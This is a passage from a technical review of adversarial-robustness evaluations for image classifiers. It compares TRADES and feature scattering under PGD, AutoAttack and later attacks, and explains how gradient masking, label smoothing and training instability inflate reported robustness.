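| CIFAR-100 | Plain adversarial training | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Feature scattering | −1.0 | −15.6 |

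On SVHN, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 52.0% when the attack went from 20 to 100 steps. Twenty steps were clearly too few, and 100 may also have been. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 46.2% to 30.6% when only the attack's loss changed, so about a third of the images that had seemed robust under PGD-100 were not.

The loss can matter this much because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. Suppose two perturbed images both give that class a probability of 0.40. In the first, a single wrong class has 0.39, while in the second the nine wrong classes have about 0.07 each. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.92, although the network is much closer to mislabelling the first. The CW loss is higher for the first image, so it can guide the attack better. *RayS* gives the same reason why attacks based on cross-entropy can overlook promising perturbations.

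Zhang and Wang attributed the gap in accuracy between PGD and CW to training with a one-step attack that did not use labels. They told the reviewers that the gap was smaller under stronger attacks, but with 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 it narrowed only from 8.0 points to 7.6, with accuracy at 66.4% under PGD and 58.8% under CW.

Zhang and Wang also used random restarts incorrectly for those two figures, as another reviewer pointed out. They ran each attack five times on the whole test set and reported the lowest accuracy from any single run. An image should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly in all five runs. Suppose the test set has four images, A to D, and one run fools the network on A and B while another fools it on B and C. Each run gives an accuracy of 50%, but the network classifies only D correctly in both, so the correct figure is 25%. In its decision on the paper,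 NeurIPS encouraged Zhang and Wang to correct this, add more gradient-free attacks and release their models. They published a trained CIFAR-10 network along with their code.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* found another sign when it doubled the attack budget to 16/255. The larger budget allows every perturbation the smaller one does and many more, so accuracy should fall sharply. Under PGD, a MART model's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 34.0%, but the feature-scattering model's fell only from 67.5% to 61.5%. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a sample of only about 200 images, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large difference. AutoAttack lowered the feature-scattering model's accuracy to 39.0% at the original budget of 8/255, so PGD was missing many adversarial examples even at 16/255.

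## Which defence is more robust when both face the same attacks?

The published accuracies under PGD-20, 56.6% for TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) and 70.5% for feature scattering (Zhang and Wang), don't show which method is more robust. The two teams used different networks, training lengths and perturbation budgets (0.031 for TRADES and 8/255 for feature scattering).

Each team also chose its own attack settings, and step size can matter far more than the small difference in budget. When Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on the released feature-scattering network, its accuracy was 67.4% with steps of a tenth of the budget and 57.3% with steps of twice the budget. The same change in step size moved the TRADES network's accuracy by only one point.

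An attack can be strong against one network and weak against another, even with identical settings. A fair comparison therefore needs an attack that works well on both without being tuned for either. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for this purpose.

### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image, with the same settings for every model. The first two use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

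A fixed step size can prevent PGD from reaching the highest loss. Suppose the loss on a one-pixel image is highest when the pixel's value is 104, and the attack starts at 101. With steps of 5, the pixel alternates between 101 and 106 for as long as the attack runs.

Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget, which are large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and shortens them when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

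- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last check, and the attack did not shorten its steps at that check.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the best image it has found. If the pixel is at 106 in that image, a step of 2.5 moves it to 103.5, much closer to the peak. Auto-PGD also carries a quarter of each move over into the next, which this example ignores. The tester only has to choose the number of steps.

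The first of the four attacks uses Auto-PGD to raise the cross-entropy. This loss has a weakness described earlier, which is that very large logits can reduce its gradient to zero. The second attack therefore uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For a cat photograph with the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, the DLR loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0), or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 1,000, so the DLR loss is still −0.5, but the cross-entropy falls from 0.41 to a number that a computer rounds to zero. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the DLR loss, because the constant cancels out in both differences. The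 DLR loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss, which compares the true class with one chosen wrong class and slightly changes the denominator. On CIFAR-10, it runs 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes. Targeting lowers accuracy much more for feature scattering than for TRADES. Auto-PGD with the basic DLR loss and five random starts reduced the feature-scattering network's accuracy to 49.0%, and the targeted version reduced it to 37.3%. For TRADES, the figures were 54.0% and 53.1%.

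The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget. At each step, it treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and estimates the distance to it. For the one-pixel classifier from the first section, the logit for "light" at a value of 100 is 1.75 below the logit for "dark", and this gap shrinks by 0.25 for each unit of added brightness, so the boundary is 7 units away, inside the budget of 8. If both logits are 1,000 times larger, the gap is 1,750 and shrinks by 250 per unit, so the estimated distance is still 7. FAB also takes 100 steps for each of nine target classes.

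The last attack, Square Attack, changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a mistake. It measures this from the network's output scores, without using gradients, and can test up to 5,000 modified images for each original.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail on it, just as every run must fail when a single attack is repeated. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks this way, and 13 had an accuracy more than 10 percentage points below the published figure. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but don't claim that it finds every adversarial example.

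### The results on CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on publicly available networks for all three methods, using the full set of 10,000 test images:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Plain adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% |

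Under AutoAttack, TRADES was 16.4 points more accurate than feature scattering. The reported figures had put feature scattering four points ahead, but they came from different attacks, 1,000 steps of PGD for TRADES and CW-100 for feature scattering. Under AutoAttack, feature scattering was also 7.4 points behind plain adversarial training, which it had appeared to beat by a wide margin. The lead of TRADES over plain adversarial training hardly changed, from 9.4 points to 9.0.

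The TRADES network had a slight advantage because Croce and Hein kept its original budget of 0.031 and attacked the other two with 8/255. The difference is about a tenth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. TRADES lost 32 points over a budget of 7.9 steps, an average of about four points per step, so the smaller budget probably helped it by less than half a point. Sampling error is also small, about half a point for each figure. However, the test covers only one network per method, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

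The four attacks gave these results separately:

| Attack | TRADES | Plain adversarial training | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 55.28% | 44.75% | 64.42% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 53.10% | 44.28% | 37.29% |
| FAB | 53.45% | 44.75% | 38.48% |
| Square Attack | 59.43% | 53.10% | 59.12% |
| All four combined | 53.08% | 44.04% | 36.64% |

Results from the three gradient-based attacks differ by at most 2.2 points for TRADES, but by 27 points for feature scattering. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone would have put feature scattering nine points ahead, and Square Attack alone would have shown the two as about equal. The reversal doesn't depend on a single attack, since feature scattering was much less robust than TRADES under both FAB and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, which search in different ways. Combining the attacks added little to the best one,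 succeeding on two more images for TRADES and 65 more for feature scattering.

These figures are all upper bounds, so a better attack could still lower the TRADES network's 53.08%. TRADES's lead therefore depends partly on how well it has withstood later attacks.

### Matched attacks that give the wrong order

Using the same attack on both networks is necessary for a fair comparison, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer. Croce and Hein also tested the networks with ordinary PGD, using 100 steps and five random starts. They tried three losses and three step sizes, which they set as multiples of the budget ε:

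| Loss | Step size | TRADES | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ε/10 | 55.28% | 67.38% |
| Cross-entropy | ε/4 | 55.24% | 66.79% |
| Cross-entropy | 2ε | 56.24% | 57.31% |
| CW | ε/10 | 54.05% | 55.98% |
| CW | ε/4 | 54.06% | 55.30% |
| CW | 2ε | 55.16% | 48.59% |
| DLR | ε/10 | 54.25% | 55.69% |
| DLR | ε/4 | 54.20% | 54.73% |
| DLR | 2ε | 55.28% | 46.57% |

Each row compares the two networks under the same attack, and feature scattering is ahead in seven of the nine. But each figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure for each network is the most informative. By that measure TRADES is ahead, with 54.05% to feature scattering's 46.57%, as it is under AutoAttack.

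The largest step size was the least effective against TRADES and the most effective against feature scattering. Someone who chose the step size by testing on TRADES would have picked a smaller one and concluded that feature scattering was more robust.

### Did feature scattering simply favour clean accuracy?

Feature scattering could have a lower robust accuracy because it balances clean and robust accuracy differently. It misclassifies 10.0% of unmodified images (its natural error), compared with 15.1% for TRADES. But AutoAttack found a way to turn a correct answer into a wrong one on 53.3% of images (its boundary error), compared with 31.8% for TRADES.

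A fairer comparison would use a TRADES network with a similar clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' β = 1 network comes fairly close, at 88.64%, and had an accuracy of 49.14% under PGD-20. Croce and Hein didn't test this network, but the β = 6 network's accuracy was 3.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. If the β = 1 network lost as much, it would have about 45.6%, nine points more than feature scattering. Feature scattering looks more robust under FGSM, a weaker attack, with an accuracy of 78.4% in its own paper, compared with 56.4% for the β = 1 network in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

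The β = 1 network still has 1.3 points less clean accuracy than feature scattering, and when β is low, each additional point of clean accuracy comes with a much larger drop in robust accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the smaller ResNet-18, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.1 raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points and cut robust accuracy by 15. At that rate, gaining the last 1.3 points would reduce robust accuracy by about six points, leaving TRADES at roughly 40%. This estimate combines two networks and two attacks, so TRADES' remaining three-point lead over feature scattering is too small to be reliable. With β lowered to reach 90% clean accuracy, TRADES might be no more robust than feature scattering.

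Other training methods have combined high clean accuracy with much more robustness than feature scattering. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the logits of a network trained on clean images to guide the training of a robust one. One version, which builds on TRADES, had a clean accuracy of 88.22% and a robust accuracy of 57.55%. That robust accuracy is almost a point higher than that of TRADES with β = 6, and AutoAttack would have to lower it by 21 points to match feature scattering. But this version sets the weight on the TRADES penalty to zero, so its success is not evidence for the penalty. It shows only that a network can reach 88% clean accuracy without its robust accuracy falling to 37%.

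Croce and Hein's results include a closer match. Yair Carmon and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10, the same type of network as in feature scattering, with the TRADES loss and 500,000 additional unlabelled images. The table compares it with feature scattering and with networks from three other methods that reached at least 90% clean accuracy:

| Training method | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
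|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss with unlabelled images | Yes | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | No | 89.98% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | No | 90.25% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | No | 91.51% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first network | No | 92.80% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second network | No | 92.82% | 26.93% |

Carmon and colleagues' network was 22.9 points more robust than the feature-scattering network, with almost the same clean accuracy. The additional images probably account for much of this difference, since they also helped plain adversarial training in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments.

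Feature scattering looks better when compared only with networks trained without additional images. None of those in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests beat it on both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. It also did better under AutoAttack than the two bilateral networks, although one of those had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%. Feature scattering therefore offers a compromise, with high clean accuracy and some robustness. But the AutoAttack results contradict the original claim that it improved on plain adversarial training in both respects.

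### What later attacks found

In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu tested both released networks with an attack that uses a network's internal features. They trained a small classifier on the output of an intermediate layer, without changing the network. The attack followed gradients from a mixture of that classifier's logits and the network's own. It counted as successful only if the resulting image fooled the original network.

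They also ran older attacks on the same networks, with TRADES again at a budget of 0.031 and feature scattering at 8/255:

| Attack | TRADES | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 55.50% | 69.01% |
| FAB, 100 steps | 53.96% | 43.42% |
| LAFEAT, up to 6,000 passes through the network per image | 52.98% | 36.02% |
| LAFEAT, up to 100,000 passes per image | 52.94% | 35.94% |

Feature scattering was 13.5 points ahead under PGD, but TRADES was 17.0 points ahead under the strongest version of LAFEAT. Raising the limit from 6,000 passes to 100,000 led to successful attacks on only four more images for TRADES and eight for feature scattering. More computing power alone is therefore unlikely to lower either defence's accuracy much, although a different kind of attack still could.

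The lowest accuracy on the TRADES project's public list, 52.92%, is almost the same as the LAFEAT result. Given these two results, several years after *LAFEAT* was published, it is reasonable to think that known attacks can't reduce this network's accuracy much below 53%.

Two other evaluations tested feature scattering without the released TRADES network. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues built a tool that searches for the best attack on a particular model. It tries different algorithms, losses and settings, and can replace or remove parts of the network to make the gradients more useful. For feature scattering, the search took about 12 hours and produced an attack that reduced accuracy to 37.11%. AutoAttack reduced it to 36.74% in their run, so tailoring the attack to this defence gave no improvement over AutoAttack.

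*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes an unrelated method with a similar name. It chooses a starting direction suited to the model under attack, whereas most attacks start from a random point within the budget. Adding this change to an attack that takes repeated gradient-sign steps lowered feature scattering's accuracy from 55.00% to 38.24%. A second change, which gives up on images that seem too hard to attack, lowered it to 36.70%. Together, the two changes reduced the accuracy of three other defences by at most 1.3 points.

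These attacks search in different ways, but the strongest version of each reduces feature scattering's accuracy to between 35.9% and 37.1%. An error in AutoAttack is therefore very unlikely to explain the reversal.

### CIFAR-100 and SVHN

The evidence for TRADES's lead comes from CIFAR-10. Two teams, Croce and Hein, and Yu and colleagues, also attacked CIFAR-100 networks, but none trained with TRADES or feature scattering, and neither team tested any network on SVHN. The feature scattering paper reported large leads on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but over plain and bilateral adversarial training.

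*Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally* (2021) compares TRADES, feature scattering and plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100, using 20-step PGD and CW attacks with a range of perturbation budgets. Under CW with a budget of 4, TRADES was substantially more robust than the other two methods, but with large budgets it was less robust than both. In most other comparisons, TRADES performed about as well as plain adversarial training, while feature scattering improved robustness across a wide range of budgets.

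This comparison uses the same attacks on both methods, but their order on CIFAR-100 could change under a stronger test. On CIFAR-10, 20-step attacks also favoured feature scattering, and a stronger test reversed the order. Zhang and Wang's own CIFAR-100 results depended heavily on which loss the attack used.

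## Why did the feature-scattering figure fall, and can TRADES mislead in the same way?

AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of feature scattering from the reported 60.6% to 36.6%. An explanation has to cover both why the original attacks missed so many adversarial examples and why the network had more of them than a network trained with plain adversarial training. Three unusual properties of the method could be responsible: its inner attack isn't designed to cause wrong answers, that attack takes a single step as large as the perturbation budget, and training uses heavily smoothed labels.

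### When two parts of the loss pull apart

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, explain the missed adversarial examples through the CW loss, which they call the margin loss. An attack can increase this loss by raising the highest wrong logit or by lowering the true class's logit, and the loss gradient is the sum of the gradients for these two changes. At some pixels the two gradients have opposite signs, and the sum takes the sign of the larger one. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one dominates in this way and sends the attack in a poor direction.

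An invented one-pixel image shows how this can happen. The pixel has a value of 100, the attack can change it by up to 8, and the logit for the true class, "dark", is 2 above the logit for "light". Between 98 and 102, each unit of added brightness lowers the dark logit by 0.3 and the light logit by 0.1, so the attack brightens the pixel to shrink the gap. Above 102, the dark logit stops falling but the light logit keeps falling, so the gap grows again. The attack gets stuck near 102, where "dark" still leads by 1.6.

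In the other direction, the gap first grows to 2.4 at 98. Below 98, the dark logit stays constant while the light logit rises by 0.5 per unit, so at 92 the light logit is higher by 0.6. An attack that maximized only the light logit would have moved down from the start and found the adversarial example at 92.

Ma and colleagues measure this problem in real networks using the pixel values where the two gradients point in opposite directions. They add up the net gradient wherever the first aim's gradient is larger, do the same for the second, and divide the larger total by the smaller. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, this ratio was much higher for the feature-scattering network than for networks given ordinary training or plain adversarial training.

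They then ran 20 steps of PGD with only the half of the margin loss that raises the highest wrong logit. This worked less well than the full loss against plain adversarial training, as expected from an attack with less information, but better against feature scattering. With feature scattering, the full loss was therefore steering the attack away from adversarial examples that half of it could find.

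Their Margin Decomposition (MD) attack uses this result. For the first 20 steps, it optimizes only one of the two parts of the margin loss, switching to the other at the next restart. For the remaining 80 steps, it uses the full margin loss. The feature-scattering network's accuracy fell from 69.4% under PGD with 100 steps and five restarts to 42.2% under MD. With the same change of attack, TRADES's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 52.7%.

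Imbalance between the two aims explains only part of the fall. Targeting each wrong class in turn, still with the ordinary margin loss, lowered feature scattering's accuracy to 43.4%. Combining targets with the separate aims lowered it to 36.7%, only 0.6 points below its accuracy under AutoAttack's targeted DLR attack. Fixed targets may help so much because of label smoothing, which trains the network to give all the wrong classes equal probability. The leading wrong class could therefore change from one attack step to the next, and without a fixed target, successive steps would push the input towards different classes.

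More computing power did not solve the problem. When Ma and colleagues ran 400 steps of PGD from 100 random starts, accuracy on 1,000 images was still 64.1%. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, made the attack weaker than ordinary PGD. Other changes to the attack helped more. Croce and Hein lowered accuracy by roughly 10 to 12 points either by replacing cross-entropy with another loss or by taking steps twice the size of the budget. They suggest that some defences make the loss unsuitable for following gradients, and that PGD with such large steps works more like a partly guided random search.

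### Why the usual checks missed it

Ma and colleagues also ran the five usual checks for misleading gradients on feature scattering, and the network passed them all. PGD was more effective than the single-step FGSM attack, and it succeeded on every image when given an unlimited budget. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network did little damage. SPSA, which estimates slopes from the network's outputs, did no better than PGD. They tried 100,000 random points within the budget for each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, and found no adversarial examples.

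They conclude that imbalanced gradients differ from the forms of masking these checks were designed to find. But RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label, had beaten the white-box attack PGD on the same defence. A black-box attack beating a white-box one is among the five signs of masking, so the result of the check depends on which black-box attack is used.

SPSA failed because it still tries to raise a loss, even though it doesn't use the network's gradients, and that loss was misleading. When Ma and colleagues gave SPSA the two-stage losses from their attack, its success rate against feature scattering rose from 28.2% to 45.6%. RayS doesn't have this weakness, because it measures the distance at which the label changes and needs no loss.

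### What label smoothing contributes

Ma and colleagues suspected label smoothing because the three defences with the largest drops from PGD to MD all soften their training labels. To test this, they trained WRN-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without smoothing of 0.5:

| Training method | FGSM | PGD | MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary training with smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
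| Plain adversarial training | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Plain adversarial training with smoothing | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

With plain adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD by 5.8 points and left accuracy under MD almost unchanged. With ordinary training, smoothing made a network with no measurable robustness look slightly robust. Smoothing was the only planned difference within each pair, so this is good evidence that it can inflate PGD results. But it can't explain the whole overestimate, because the gap between PGD and MD was 27.2 points for feature scattering and only 6.6 for plain adversarial training with smoothing.

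Earlier work had treated the effect as a benefit. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argues that smoothing makes networks more robust, at least against attacks that use gradients. It assumes that each logit changes at a constant rate near the image. Smoothing makes the rates for the true class and a wrong class more similar, so an attack needs a larger perturbation to reverse the order of their logits.

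However, smoothing also brings the logits closer together, as the same paper notes, so an attack has a smaller gap to close. For example, halving every logit halves both the gap and the rate at which an attack can close it, so the attack needs a perturbation of the same size. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also found that smoothing defeats most gradient-based attacks, but concluded that it doesn't provide stable robustness.

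The closest thing to a test for feature scattering itself is a comparison in the author response to the NeurIPS reviewers, where smoothing of 0.5 raised accuracy under PGD from 35.3% to 68.4%. AutoAttack later found 36.6% on the released network, which used the same smoothing. If PGD was accurate for the network without smoothing, almost none of the 33-point gain was real. PGD may have overestimated that network's robustness too, in which case more of the gain was real. Running AutoAttack on both versions would show how much.

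### What the single step adds

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, built a training method, Mask-AT, to show how a simple recipe can fool PGD. It works as follows:

1. Change every pixel value by a random amount of up to η times the budget.
2. Take one FGSM step, using the true label.
3. Return any value that is more than 8/255 from the original to the nearest edge of the permitted range.
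4. Train the network on the result with smoothed labels.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD-20. Without smoothing, a larger η raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, which reached 0% at η = 6. With η still at 6, increasing the smoothing to 0.75 raised the measured robust accuracy to about 75%.

This robustness is very unlikely to have been real. At η = 6, the random change can be as large as 48 on the 0-to-255 scale, so it mostly drowns out the attack. If the FGSM step is the size of the budget and the gradient points upwards, half of the pixel values end at the upper edge of the allowed range, a third at the lower edge, and the rest in between. The network therefore trains mainly on noise, and the noise-based baseline in the TRADES paper had only 0.15% accuracy under PGD-20. A figure of 75% would also be far above 59.5%, the best CIFAR-10 result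 at this budget in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests. That result came from a larger network and 500,000 additional images.

When Naseer and colleagues then replaced the single step with ten, the combination of smoothing and noise inflated PGD accuracy much less, in line with the modest effect that Ma and colleagues found for plain adversarial training. Ma and colleagues suggest that the effect is smaller because multi-step attacks push training images towards particular wrong classes, which makes it harder for the network to keep the probabilities of all the wrong classes equal. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tests it directly.

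One-step training without heavy smoothing doesn't necessarily make PGD overestimate robustness. Eric Wong and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples from a random start, and in Croce and Hein's tests AutoAttack lowered its accuracy only from the reported 46.1% to 43.2%. The most likely cause of feature scattering's large overestimate is therefore the combination of one-step training and strong smoothing. However, Mask-AT doesn't exactly reproduce feature scattering, since its random start at η = 6 is six times as large as feature scattering's.

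Naseer and colleagues also offer a proof that smoothing causes masking by weakening gradients, but it is less convincing than their experiment. For each class, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit is the predicted probability minus the target. They claim that a smoothed target always makes this difference smaller. But if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the difference is −0.1 with an ordinary label and +0.4 with smoothing of 0.5. The proof also concerns the training loss, while an attacker can use ordinary labels.

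### Does the feature-scattering objective matter?

Related defences can be used to separate the effect of the inner objective from that of the rest of the training recipe. Haichao Zhang, first author of the feature scattering paper, also co-wrote the papers on bilateral adversarial training and adversarial interpolation training. Both methods change images and labels, but interpolation training does so using pairs of training examples. A fourth method, sensible adversarial learning, is from a different team and stops perturbing an image once the loss reaches a threshold, for example when the probability of the true class has fallen to 0.7.

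All four methods lost more than 20 points when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack:

| Training method | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 23.96 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% | 32.25 |
| Bilateral, first network | 58.6% | 29.35% | 29.25 |
| Bilateral, second network | 66.9% | 26.93% | 39.97 |
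| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 34.22% | 23.01 |

The bilateral attack seeks misclassification by moving towards the most likely wrong class, and its results fell further than those of feature scattering. Robustness can therefore be greatly overestimated even when the objective takes wrong answers into account. Mask-AT, which uses the true labels, also suggests this. The three methods with a shared author all soften their labels, but sensible adversarial learning shows that the same failure can arise in other ways. Ma and colleagues conjecture that training around a fixed probability threshold makes the wrong classes equally likely, much as label smoothing does.

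The objective could still explain why feature scattering has less real robustness than plain adversarial training. The earlier example in which two images exchange features shows how it could overlook a harmful perturbation, but not how often this happens in practice. Ma and colleagues' AutoAttack results allow a better comparison, because they used a budget of 8/255 for every network and included a bilateral network trained with that budget, whereas the two in the previous table used 4:

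| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 52.54% |
| Plain adversarial training | 87.25% | 44.45% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral, training budget 8 | 90.73% | 36.61% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 36.46% |

Feature scattering, bilateral training and interpolation perturb images in different ways, yet their robust accuracies under AutoAttack are within 0.2 points of one another. Zhang and Wang had reported that feature scattering beat bilateral training by 13 points under PGD-20 with this budget, and they had attributed most of the improvement to optimal transport on the basis of their experiments. The AutoAttack results show no sign of a benefit from optimal transport. The low robustness of all three methods may have more to do with what they share, such as the softened labels, than with any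 one objective. But each figure comes from a single network, and the methods differ in several other ways.

The table also removes a small advantage that TRADES had in Croce and Hein's comparison, where its perturbation limit was 0.031, slightly below 8/255. At 8/255, TRADES is about half a point less accurate, but it still leads feature scattering by 15.9 points.

### Two TRADES runs with the same settings

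The released TRADES network has held up well, but this doesn't guarantee that every network trained with TRADES will. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, batches of 256 images, a learning rate of 0.1 and a budget of 8/255. Two runs that differed only in their random seed gave these results:

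| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

Anyone who tested both networks with PGD-10 would have chosen the second, which had higher clean and robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack it was about half as robust as the first. Square Attack, a black-box attack that doesn't use gradients, was by far the most effective single attack on the unstable second network. Li and colleagues attribute its advantage over the white-box attacks to gradient masking.

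The way they chose a network may have made the problem worse. They tested each run with PGD-10 after every pass through the training set and kept the version with the highest accuracy, as many researchers do. If masking raises accuracy under PGD, this rule tends to select a version from when the network was masked.

### Which settings make a run unstable

Li and colleagues then trained ten CIFAR-100 networks with each of several settings. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The table shows the number of unstable runs out of ten:

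| Batch size | Learning rate | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

On this dataset, β affects stability most. All 50 runs with β = 1 were unstable, compared with two of the 50 with β = 6. With β = 3, smaller batches or a higher learning rate make instability more likely.

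These runs kept the learning rate constant, but researchers often lower it during training. When Li and colleagues divided it by ten after 100 and 150 passes, all three runs with β = 1 were still unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack. None of the three runs with β = 3 was unstable, nor were any with β = 6.

The number of classes may also matter. With batches of 256, only one of six CIFAR-10 runs was unstable at β = 1, and none was at β = 3 or β = 6. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1, all three at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Li and colleagues link instability to the number of classes, but the datasets also differ in image size and training images per class, and some groups of runs are very small.

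The main comparison between TRADES and feature scattering is largely safe from this problem because it uses CIFAR-10 and β = 6. The released TRADES network also shows no sign of instability, since Square Attack was the least effective of AutoAttack's attacks against it. The earlier estimate that a β = 1 network would have about 45.6% accuracy under AutoAttack is more doubtful, because it assumed that AutoAttack would lower accuracy by as much as it did for β = 6. If the β = 1 network came from an unstable run, the true figure could be much lower.

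### Two ways to detect the problem

Li and colleagues use two measures of whether an attack is working properly. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) estimates how much further the attack could still raise the loss:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\delta \in S}\, \left\langle x + \delta - x^k,\; \nabla_x L(x^k) \right\rangle$$

Here x is the original image, x^k is the perturbed image after k steps, and S is the set of permitted perturbations. The angle brackets mean that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added. FOSC is how much more the loss could rise within S if its slope stayed the same as at the point where the attack stopped.

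For the one-pixel classifier from the first section, an attack that stops at 106 could still move 2 units, to 108. The slope at 106 is 0.109, so FOSC is 0.22. An attack that stops at 101 could still move 7 units, and the slope at 101 is 0.046, so FOSC is 0.32. At 108, FOSC is zero because the attack has reached the edge and can't improve.

A low value is therefore usually a good sign, but FOSC can fail to detect masking that removes the gradient altogether. If both logits are 1,000 times larger, the slope at 101 rounds to zero, so FOSC is also zero even though the attack has made no progress.

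The other measure, step-wise gradient cosine similarity (SGCS), shows how consistent the attack's direction is across steps. It is the average cosine similarity between the signs of the gradient at every pair of steps, with one sign for each pixel value. If 75% of the signs agree between two steps and 25% don't, their similarity is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A value of 1 means that the direction never changes, and a low value suggests that the loss is so uneven that the slope at one step barely predicts the slope at the next.

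In the unstable run, FOSC rose sharply and SGCS fell in the same epochs. Accuracy under PGD-10 changed only slightly, so someone monitoring accuracy alone could easily have missed the problem. The loss around the images was also much more jagged than in the regular run.

### Why TRADES runs become unstable

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the min-max structure of TRADES, in which the inner attack increases the KL divergence and training then reduces it. They argue that the network can overfit to this attack and end up with weights that make it hard for gradient-based attacks to change the logits much.

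As FOSC rose in one unstable run, the gap between accuracy on clean and attacked training images suddenly shrank, and at times the network did better on the attacked ones. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a similar reversal with label leaking, where the perturbation reveals the correct class. But the inner attack in TRADES doesn't use labels, and Li and colleagues think the network learns to block the attack rather than recognise a pattern in it.

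They also looked at individual batches from the point where the instability began. The gradients of the KL term and the full loss spiked together, while the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. In the same batches, the direction of the full gradient changed abruptly over a single training step. This links the KL term to the instability, but it doesn't show which caused the other.

Li and colleagues found stronger evidence by keeping the TRADES loss but replacing its inner attack with ten steps of PGD that raised the cross-entropy on the true label. The resulting networks averaged 24.2% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.0% under AutoAttack, a gap of 4.2 points, and showed almost no instability. Unstable TRADES runs had an average gap of 14.7 points. The change seems to remove the problem, but it lowered clean accuracy to 50.3%, from 53.4% for regular TRADES runs.

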